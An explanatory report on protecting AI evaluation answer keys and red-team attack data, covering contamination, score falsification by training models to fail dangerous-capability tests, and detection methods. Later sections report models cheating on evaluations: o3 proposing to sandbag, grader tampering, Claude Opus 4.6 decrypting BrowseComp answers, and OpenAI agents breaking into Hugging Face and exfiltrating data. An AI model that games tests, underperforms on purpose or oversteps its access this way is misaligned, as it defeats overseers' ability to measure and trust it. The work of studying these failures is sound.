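# Security of AI evaluation answer keys and attack datasets: how stolen evaluation data could be misused and how it is protected

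## What evaluation data consists of and who might want it

Evaluation data includes the questions used to test an AI system, the correct answers, the software that grades the replies, and the records of each test run. Much of it is valuable only while it stays secret, because a model that had access to the answers beforehand can pass without the skill the test is meant to measure. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, also produces a collection of inputs that made the system misbehave. Those inputs would work just as well for an attacker without permission.

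The data is worth stealing in large part because people act on the results of these tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

### A small benchmark, from writing to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to measure what a model can do. Suppose a university group wants to know how well AI models repair payroll software. It writes 100 tasks, each with a faulty program and a complaint from an imaginary employer, such as that the program pays the night shift at the day rate. These test items are worth stealing even without the group's solutions, because a developer who had them before the evaluation could pay programmers to solve them and train a model on the results.

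The group then repairs each program and writes down the payslips that a correct version must print. An answer key is whatever lets a test taker produce passing answers without doing the task, so it includes both the repaired programs and the payslips. If the group generates the payslips with a script and a secret starting number, the key also includes that number, because anyone who has it and the script can reproduce the payslips.

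The scorer is the program or model that decides whether a submission passes. Here a program compares the payslips from the submitted repair with the expected ones. The group also asks for a short written explanation of the fault. A program can't mark this by simple comparison, so a second language model marks it against a rubric, which lists the criteria for each grade. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, allows for such judges, provided that evaluators check a sample of the marks against human ones. A thief with the rubric learns what the judge rewards, and an answer may be able to meet those criteria without being good.

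In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use "benchmark content" to mean the items, the answer key, the scorer and the rule that combines many marks into one number. They argue for keeping this content private and publishing the design, meaning what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so.

The group divides its tasks before the scored run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result, with no overlap. The group assigns 4, 70 and 26 tasks to these uses. It publishes the 4 as samples and withholds the other 96 from the public and from developers as a held-out set. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched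 a programme that also tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Because the group's published figure is based on only 26 items, each extra pass adds almost four percentage points, and a list of which 26 count would be valuable on its own.

To run the test, the group has to send every item, though not the answer key, to the developer's computers, where the model runs. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission exam. Human candidates remember little of what they read, whereas a company that serves a model can log each prompt it receives.

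Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of prompts, replies, tool use and any recorded reasoning. The Network advises evaluators to keep all of this, including the judge's logs, and Kirgis and colleagues also want the record to include the grader's input, rubric and decision. This is sound practice for finding out why a model failed, but it means the transcripts contain copies of the test items and part of the answer key. Even if the rubric is deleted, the transcript of any successful attempt still contains a working repair. Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting transcripts and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

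The model repairs 13 of the 26 programs, and the group publishes a score of 50%. If the group wants to give the same test to next year's models, it has to keep everything used to produce that score secret, except the design and the four samples.

### A red-team exercise

Suppose a payroll company has built an assistant that reads staff emails and updates records. It hires five people to spend two weeks attacking the assistant and two competing products. They write attack inputs, which are messages intended to make the assistant do something its owner forbids. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block.

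The company records what the assistant did in response to each input. A payroll assistant's harmful response is usually an action, such as changing a bank account in a simulated record, while a general chatbot's can be text. If testers get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the file keeps that explanation, which is useful even to someone with no interest in AI.

The testers also keep notes on why they tried each input, what failed and what they changed before the next attempt. These notes are attack reasoning, and the inputs are an attack dataset whether or not they come with notes and results. The testers also record success rates, for example 1% of attempts against the company's own assistant and 6% against a competitor's. An attacker could use these rates to decide which product to try first.

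Real exercises can be much larger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to steer AI agents (models that act through software tools) with instructions hidden in material such as emails and code. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

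The organisers published those rates but held back nearly all the attacks. Each partner company received the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, and the British and American government AI testing institutes received everything. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen, a downloadable model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Participants still know the attacks they wrote, but they saw the models under random false names, so they could not tell from their own notes which product an attack had worked on.

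### Contamination, theft and tampering

Contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, often happens without theft. It can occur because a benchmark is on the public web and developers train on much of the web. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports data leakage in 57% of the papers on language-model security that it reviews. In an experiment for the same review, researchers trained models to spot vulnerable code and added between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data. Scores rose almost linearly with the share added.

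*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes benchleaking, in which the test examples themselves enter training, from benchmaxxing, in which a developer without the test trains on similar examples or tunes to the answer format. The researchers examined four base models, which are models before their final rounds of training, on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average, 85.17. When the researchers marked every leaked example wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four. The 16.62-point drop is an upper bound on how much the detected leaks raised its score, because the model might have solved some of those examples without training on them.

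Benchmarks of this kind are public, so this did not require theft. Theft means taking, without permission, what the holder was keeping secret. It can have the same effect on a score as an accident, but a thief can choose the target. The obvious target is the held-out set, whose secrecy was the reason to believe the score.

Reading a secret file also differs from altering one. Hamin and Edelman make a related distinction in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which describes their search of transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. They use "solution contamination" for cases where a model finds information that reveals the solution, and "grader gaming" for cases where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Models succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of security puzzles. On one of the Center's internal benchmarks,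 they succeeded in at least 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that went further and tampered with the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done.

An agent in the payroll test breaks secrecy if it opens the expected payslips, and tampers with the test if it edits the scorer so that every repair passes. The group can undo the edit by restoring a clean copy of the scorer and running the test again. If the agent has seen the payslips, the group will have to write new tasks because the answers are no longer secret.

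### Who would steal it

Developers have the most obvious motive to obtain an answer key. Truong and colleagues mention the attention and investment that come with topping a leaderboard, and the penalties that can follow a poor grade on a safety test. A developer may also want a *lower* score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, if a high one would delay a release or require more safeguards. Someone with the key could train a model to miss those particular questions while leaving the ability intact. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and models have also come up with it on their own. Kirgis and colleagues quote recorded reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 proposed answering physics questions wrongly to avoid appearing too good at them.

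Working attacks are worth money to a criminal, who has little use for scores. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants needed about 31 attempts for each success, and roughly 200 against the most resistant model. A thief who steals a file of successful attacks can avoid making those attempts. Attackers outside a competition could avoid even more of them, because they cannot read the whole conversation first as the participants did, though an attack written for one staged situation may need reworking for another.

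There is good evidence that outsiders read what customers send to AI services. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos submitted about two million prompts containing canaries, unique markers whose later appearance shows that somebody has read the data. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that strangers opened the planted web addresses and used the planted cloud credentials. Techno-Science's German-language account, *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt*, adds that the signs pointed to breaches at three or more hosting companies and that some login attempts began within hours. Test items and attack inputs can travel by the same routes. However, these intruders went for credentials, and neither account suggests that they were looking for test items.

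States' interest in evaluation data is harder to judge from public evidence. An intelligence service could use a red-team file to attack AI assistants that another government's staff rely on. It might value the test questions more, since a government's questions about weapons or computer intrusion reveal what that government worries about and how much it knows. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method that hides the evaluator's prompts from the model's owner and the model from the evaluator, and singles out cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as highly sensitive. In the Dragos experiment, somebody in China opened a planted address 24 days after the prompt was sent, but the location does not show whether a government was involved.

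Insiders such as question writers, graders, contractors and red-team participants already have legitimate access to some of the data, and any of them could sell it, take it to a new employer or publish it out of a grievance. Truong and colleagues also worry about companies that run private benchmarks and sell consulting to the developers they rank, because these companies have a commercial reason to shape the tests in a client's favour.

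The model under test can also look for an answer key, even if nobody told it to. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and an answer the model found can score as well as one it worked out. A model that has learned to look for answers in training may do the same in a test, where finding the key is again the easiest way to pass.

A model that seeks out the answer key to its own evaluation is reward hacking, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines as pursuing a high-scoring strategy that the designers did not want. NIST counts this as cheating regardless of what the model understood of the rules, because it harms the measurement. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards successful attempts.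 In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The tasks offered opportunities to cheat such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota, so the results measure exploitation in general and are only weak evidence of how often a model would seek an answer key.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in search of test answers, Doan and Anderson reported in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmarks, reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents in an outside firm's evaluation probed its site and impersonated its staff that October, but did not reach private data.

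Anyone who holds evaluation data therefore has to work out what a thief could do with each kind, including whether stolen attack reasoning would do more harm than a stolen test set. They also have to work out which protections work against which thieves.

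## How a stolen answer key falsifies a score, and how that is detected

Suppose the university group expands its payroll test to 500 held-out tasks, and a developer's model can repair 200 of them, or 40%, without having seen the solutions. The developer then obtains the solutions to 250 of the tasks and trains the model on them. After training, the model can reproduce 90% of those solutions when given the matching task.

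The model could already do about 100 of the 250 stolen tasks, so the theft helps only with the other 150. It now passes 135 of those from memory, which raises its total from 200 to 335 and its score from 40% to 67%, although it is no better at repairing payroll software.

To write this generally, let a be the model's true ability, c the share of the test that leaked, and r the share of leaked answers that the model recalls. Then:

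observed score = a + c·r·(1 − a)

The last factor is included because recall adds nothing on tasks the model could already do. Weak models therefore gain most, and the same leak would lift a model with a true ability of 90% only to 94.5%. Nobody can work out a model's true ability from its score alone, since 67% could also come from a 67% model with no leak or a 60% model with a smaller leak.

The formula assumes that the model recalls answers to hard and easy tasks equally often. It also makes the doubtful assumption that training on the stolen tasks doesn't help with the others. If both assumptions hold, the score rises in proportion to the share of tasks leaked, which fits the nearly linear rise reported in *Chasing Shadows*.

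### Training a model to fail

Now suppose the 500 tasks measure how well a model can break into computers, and a high score would oblige the developer to add safeguards before release. The developer steals the same half of the test but trains the model to answer those tasks wrongly. Of the 100 stolen tasks that the model could do, it recognises and fails 90. It passes 110 of the 500, which gives a score of 22%:

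observed score = a·(1 − c·r)

If the safeguards apply from 30% upwards, the developer can release the model without them, even though its true rate is 40%. This kind of falsification lowers the scores of more capable models by a larger amount. A model with a true rate of 90% would score 49.5%.

Some developers' safety policies depend on tests like this. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which launched a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, describes unaided software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety policy. A low score on such a test is evidence that a model belongs below that level.

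A regulator has more to fear from the falsely low score because ordinary use is less likely to expose it. A customer who buys a model because of an inflated payroll score will soon notice that the payslips are wrong. But few customers will find out that a model is better at intrusion than its score implied, and the first people to find out may be those trying to misuse it. A falsely high score on the intrusion test would only lead the developer to take precautions it didn't need.

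On some safety tests, though, a high score is the reassuring one. If a test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, memorised refusals can make an unsafe model look safe. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, argue that rankings increasingly influence which safety claims people trust. A false score is dangerous when it leads people to drop a precaution, which on a test of dangerous abilities means a falsely low score.

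The 22% is calculated, not measured on a real model. The formula assumes that a developer can train the failures in reliably without damaging the ability itself.

### How much contamination raises real scores

Contamination seems to be common. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hiding test prompts from a model's owner. *Double Blind Evals* also cites an experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that contamination inflates scores, and inflates them more in larger models.

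Schaeffer and colleagues trained dozens of small language models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more.

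These models had almost no mathematical ability of their own. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model they tested got 0.04% or less right, however many copies of the originals were in its training data. In the formula, a was practically zero and c was 1, so the score on the original problems directly measured r.

The finding about size comes from very small models spanning a tenfold range, and the same study found an exception. When the researchers continued training on fresh text, clean models got better at predicting the MATH solutions, while heavily contaminated models got worse. This reversal began at 32 copies for the smallest models, but at one copy for models of 93 million parameters. Larger models therefore gained more from the leak under a fixed training recipe but lost the advantage sooner with further training. In an accidental leak, the test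 may be a tiny part of a very large body of text. A thief can decide how often the model sees the answers, so r is likely to be higher after a theft.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, got a rather different result with larger models. They further trained Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, on half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each question came with reasoning written by a stronger model. Accuracy on those questions rose from 66.0% to 87.9%. On the other half, which the model had not seen, accuracy rose to 87.3%.

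This breaks the formula's second assumption. If only the leaked half had improved, the score on the whole benchmark would have been about 77%, but it was almost 88%. The gain spread much less on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where training on exact copies of half the items raised the score on that half by 16.6 points and on the other half by 2.4.

Rewording the questions did not remove the effect on MuSR either. In another experiment, the researchers reworded the questions without changing the task and mixed the new versions into the training data. They used a rate of four per 10,000 examples for each question, which is their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally for an MBPP item. All three models they tried were 10 to 11 points more accurate on *unseen* MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model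 got worse as training continued.

The two studies are compatible. Schaeffer's tiny models could only recite solutions, whereas Spiesberger's models learned something that worked across the whole benchmark. But the experiments also differed in benchmark, training stage and use of worked reasoning, so the difference in results can't be attributed to model size alone.

### Comparing the suspect test with fresh items

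The most direct check for a leak is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty, which the model cannot have trained on, and compare its scores on the two sets. The tester then has to ask whether the difference could be luck. If a model scores p on one set of n items and q on another of the same size, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly its typical chance variation, is:

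standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

Statisticians usually start to take a difference seriously at about two standard errors. The payroll and intrusion examples would come out as follows.

| Score on suspect items | Score on fresh items | Items in each set | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 40% | 500 | 8.9 |
| 67% | 40% | 26 | 2.0 |
| 43% | 40% | 500 | 1.0 |
| 22% | 40% | 500 | −6.3 |

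A gap of nine standard errors is very unlikely to be luck. The same 27-point gap would be borderline if each set had only 26 tasks, the number the university group started with. A score of 43% against 40% could easily be luck even with 500 items in each set, and the tester would need more than 2,000 in each for that gap to reach two standard errors. The comparison works equally well for detecting a model trained to fail, which scores too low on the suspect items.

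The tester only needs to submit questions and read the answers, so this method works on a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. But the tester has to write new items for each test, because items sent to a developer's computers can't be treated as fresh again.

The best-known example is in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), which introduced GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to the public benchmark GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though Cruz and Aji put the largest drop at 13%. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8k problems word for word also tended to have larger gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.36, which suggests that memorisation only partly explains the gaps. It recommends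 auditing each model separately, because subtracting an average gap from every score would make the results too low for models that had no leak and leave them too high for models with a large one.

Even a statistically significant gap may not come from a leak, because the new items may be harder. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones. Contamination should raise scores on the public questions, but 28 models averaged 3.8 points lower on them than on the held-out ones. The benchmark's documentation rightly does not treat this comparison as a contamination test. If the public questions are harder, that could hide a leak that raised scores by several points.

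A trusted solution can help distinguish difficulty from cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, compares the drop in AI agents' scores from open to hidden cases with the drop for a fixed reference design. On a building-design task, the agents' scores dropped by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs on the benchmark's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases, so treating the raw gap as overfitting would overstate the overfitting.

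On MuSR, the model's scores on the questions it had trained on and those it hadn't differed by only 0.6 points, so a tester who used the untrained half as the "fresh" set would have cleared a model whose score had risen by more than 20 points. The tester might well have cleared it after using new questions written to the same pattern, too. A tester could miss sandbagging in the same way if a model trained to fail some intrusion tasks also started failing others that resembled them.

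Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend a control benchmark, a different test of the same ability. A model that improves on the original benchmark but not on the control has probably learned the test. The model must score well above chance on the control, which Olmo 3 did not do on their control for MuSR. It scored about 28% both before and after training, when guessing would have scored about 24%, so the lack of change is weak evidence. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check that compares results across benchmarks to look for inflated scores after one of them is released.

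### Looking for traces of the file

Other methods look for signs that the model was trained on the test file itself. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses the order of the questions. Training a language model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to that text. The order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign the published order a markedly higher probability than other orders. If it does, it was probably trained on the file.

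In the simplest version, the tester joins all the questions in their published order, obtains the probability the model assigns to that text, and does the same for 99 random shuffles. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. To get stronger evidence without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the file into about 50 blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published version. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

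The researchers tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after planting ten test sets in its training data, most of them with about 1,000 questions. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more but missed the three that appeared once. For one of the detected sets, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance was about 2 in 100 billion. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies. The researchers found little evidence of contamination in public models such as LLaMA2 and Mistral.

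*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to small open models on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every one except the base version of Gemma. These results are reliable only if the published order is arbitrary. If a file numbers its questions or puts near-duplicates side by side, any model may assign the original order a higher probability. To check for this, Oren and colleagues also tested a model trained only on biomedical papers, and therefore not on the benchmarks.

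The ordering test requires the probability that the model assigns to a text the tester supplies. A service that returns only finished answers doesn't provide that probability. The tester doesn't need access to the training data or the model's parameters.

Ordinary conversation is enough to get a model to recite the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave GPT-5 the tasks and their reference solutions. GPT-5 then questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, and a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores.

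OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the automatic tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's recorded reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it. A faulty task like this can expose a leak, because passing it takes knowledge that the description doesn't supply. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

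### What a careful cheat can hide

These methods are better at finding accidental leaks than fraud. The ordering test detects a file that went into training word for word, and Oren and colleagues designed it for test sets that slip past a filter by mistake. They acknowledge that if a developer hid an encrypted copy of the test inside a model, it would be nearly impossible to detect.

Paraphrasing is a simpler way to evade tests that depend on exact wording. Spiesberger and colleagues collected training examples that restated benchmark items and ran the filters that developers use to remove test data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the examples, and all the filters together removed about 11% for one programming benchmark and under 1% for another. The filters mainly look for shared strings of text, and a restated problem may share few with the original.

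However, paraphrasing the stolen items can reduce the thief's gain. On MBPP, training on reworded items raised the score on the trained half by 8.7 points, about half the gain from exact copies. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewording removed most of the benefit, and training on the most heavily altered versions made the model worse.

Contamination is also hard to detect in models trained to reason at length before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that contamination could raise such models' scores, by about nine points on average in one set-up, and that most of ten published detection methods could do little better than guessing.

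A thief can also use only part of what was stolen. If c·r is 0.05, a model that would score 40% scores 43%, which is too small a gain to distinguish from luck by comparing with 500 fresh items. Three points won't turn a poor model into a leading one, so the need to stay hidden limits how much a cheat can gain. However, three points may be enough to move a score across a threshold. If safeguards are required at scores of 40% and above, a developer whose model would score 42% can lower the score to 39% by making the model fail 7% of the tasks it could do.

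When the scores can't show whether a model had the answers, investigators need evidence about how the test data could have reached it. Some of that evidence can come from canaries planted in the file, records of who had access, and records of what the test program showed the model.

### Auditing a leaderboard for leaks

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of evidence on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks. They distinguished three ways answers can reach a model. The answers may have been in its training data, the model may be able to look them up during the test, or the test program may supply them, for instance by including a reference answer in the prompt.

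For each benchmark, two researchers judged whether each route was open, partly open or closed. They recorded a route as closed only if they had complete evidence that it was, and treated missing evidence as unknown. Their verdicts on the 27 routes were:

| Route | Open | Partly open | Closed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure in training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
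| Leakage through the test program | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

These verdicts describe opportunities to cheat and do not show that any model did. The training route was rated only "partly open" in every case because nobody could establish whether the material was public before each model's training ended. For eight of the nine benchmarks, the tasks and at least some material containing solutions were public. The verdicts also involved much judgement, since the two researchers initially agreed on only 90 of 117 questions.

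Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in four of the nine cases, all through the test program. Three were still present in the version they examined, and the fourth was not. The leaderboard's operators can fix this kind of leak without the developer's help and without working out what the model has memorized. The researchers could not confirm that any of the audited agents had looked up answers during a test.

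Liang and colleagues had earlier reported that models were much better at guessing which file needed repair in SWE-bench Verified tasks than in tasks from elsewhere, which could be a sign of memorization. For a matched comparison, Yang and colleagues also paired 199 of the benchmark's tasks with similar repairs from the same software projects, made within a year of each other. They discarded the 98 pairs in which either description named the file that needed repair, and one more because both tasks concerned the same fault.

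On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named the right file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison tasks. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the result was inconclusive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed a gap of 7 points with a similarly wide interval. The 10-point gap for GPT-4.1 is about 1.5 standard errors, and reaching two would have taken roughly 180 pairs. Even with more pairs, the models may have trained on the comparison tasks, which were also public.

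A second experiment tested whether the models could recite the repairs themselves. It failed because the researchers' program for recognising recited code detected only one of the five answers that human reviewers identified as reproducing the specific repair. The researchers left the question open.

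## When the model under test goes looking for the answers

Yang and colleagues could not confirm that any agent had looked up answers during a test, but evaluators who search transcripts for this behaviour have found many cases. The model usually searches the web for a published solution or searches the computer it is being tested on for the answer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went much further and broke into Hugging Face.

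### How often models try to cheat

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that successful cheating was rare. Its old logs from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, showed three cases by GPT-5 and one by o3. To solve a puzzle, a model has to find a flag, a secret string that proves it has broken into the target. The two models got their flags from walkthroughs posted online after the original contests. In another case, the evaluators had left a flag in a configuration file by mistake, and agents found it.

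CAISI also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, where o3 twice fetched a later version of the software that already contained the fix. Hamin and Edelman reported successes of this kind in 0.1% of the logs. Failed attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar tests on newer models, and its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. AISI tested five models, running each 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

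AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. Its staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and they know of no passes obtained by cheating in their published results. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their recorded reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

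It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST's *Background* cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

The highest rates come from a study by the security firm Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program audited all 1,518 transcripts, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers then dropped 23 transcripts from a run in which one model had ended its attempts without acting.

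| Instruction about cheating | Tasks on which models tried to cheat | Passes | Passes with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 132 |
| Request to solve the task legitimately | 18.6% | 204 | 174 |
| Warning of automatic failure, with a list of banned actions | 8.5% | 185 | 174 |

With no instruction, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. This is much higher than CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, partly because the two figures have different denominators. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's figure is about 15%. Dreadnode also tested newer models, gave every agent a web search tool, and counted any pass with a sign of cheating, whereas CAISI counted only attempts that succeeded because of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues add that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have discouraged some cheating.

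Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating made scores up to five times higher. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks, only 2 of them without cheating. But this comparison counts every task on which a model cheated as one it could not have solved legitimately. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 9 without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20, one more than the 19 tasks it had passed, with or without cheating, when it was free to cheat.

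A fairer estimate uses only the 21 models that had valid runs under both of the first two instructions. They passed 205 tasks when the instruction didn't mention cheating, and 174 without cheating after the request. Cheating would therefore have inflated the total by at most about 18%, although each model tried each task only once per instruction, so luck could explain part of the difference. Much of the cheating apparently didn't raise the models' scores, because they could already do the tasks.

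Asking models not to cheat takes little effort and helps, but it didn't work on every model. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 30.4% of tasks with no instruction, 69.6% after the request, and none after the warning. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating after the warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. An evaluator who relies on instructions alone may therefore see fewer attempts, with a larger share of them aimed at the files that most need protection.

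### The encrypted answers to BrowseComp

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions about obscure facts that a model has to find on the web. Evaluators can't cut the model off from the internet without making the test pointless. OpenAI encrypts the published answers so they don't turn up as readable text in an ordinary search.

Anthropic ran the benchmark on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found two cases in which the model got around this protection. chatainews' *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) reproduces the company's account. After a long search for the answer, the model guessed that the question came from a test. Nobody had told it which one, but it identified the test as BrowseComp, then found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic believed this was the first documented case of its kind.

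The decryption key was in the benchmark's public source code, according to The Decoder. The model could not read the first copy of the encrypted file it found, so it found another on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. samsen-knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that one of the two cases used 40.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It also reports that unintended solutions were more common when several agents worked together (0.87% of questions) than when a single agent worked alone (0.24%), and attributes the difference to greater token use.

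Anthropic flagged 11 answers in its multi-agent run, including some from ordinary leaks that the model had come across in search results. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. Anthropic lowered the score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that the model cracked nothing, because the key was public. That is correct, and it makes the case more useful to anyone who has to store an answer key. Encryption with a published key can stop people and programs from reading the answers by accident. It gives very little protection against a model that recognises the test and has the budget to keep looking.

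### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the BrowseComp case, the model used only public material. In the summer of 2026, two months of trouble at OpenAI ended with agents taking private data from a company unconnected to their test.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. As in Cybench, the model proves success by submitting a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no open internet access. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

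Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other organisations, including many benchmarks. Models had used it to find answers before July. NIST cites a test by the company Scale AI in which blocking access to the site lowered models' performance by about 15%. Those answers were public, but in July the agents sought data that the owners had restricted.

Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and from CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Besides this customer content, the agents also reached an internal database, service credentials and some of Hugging Face's source code, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

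OpenAI describes how agents copied two private CyberGym files. Agents encrypted the first, a 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. The second was a 731 MB file from a user's account, which agents downloaded to an outside server and, a few hours later, to OpenAI's own research environment. Other agents copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one.

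These copies are a problem for the benchmark's owners whatever the agents wanted them for. Anyone could have downloaded the five parts while they were public, and the encryption may have given little protection. Hugging Face's investigators later deciphered most of the encrypted material that the agents had used in the attack. Solutions to a hacking test can also be working attacks, so a leak may help real attackers as well as make the scores less reliable.

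The companies noticed at different times, and neither at first knew what the other had seen.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to odd behaviour by agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
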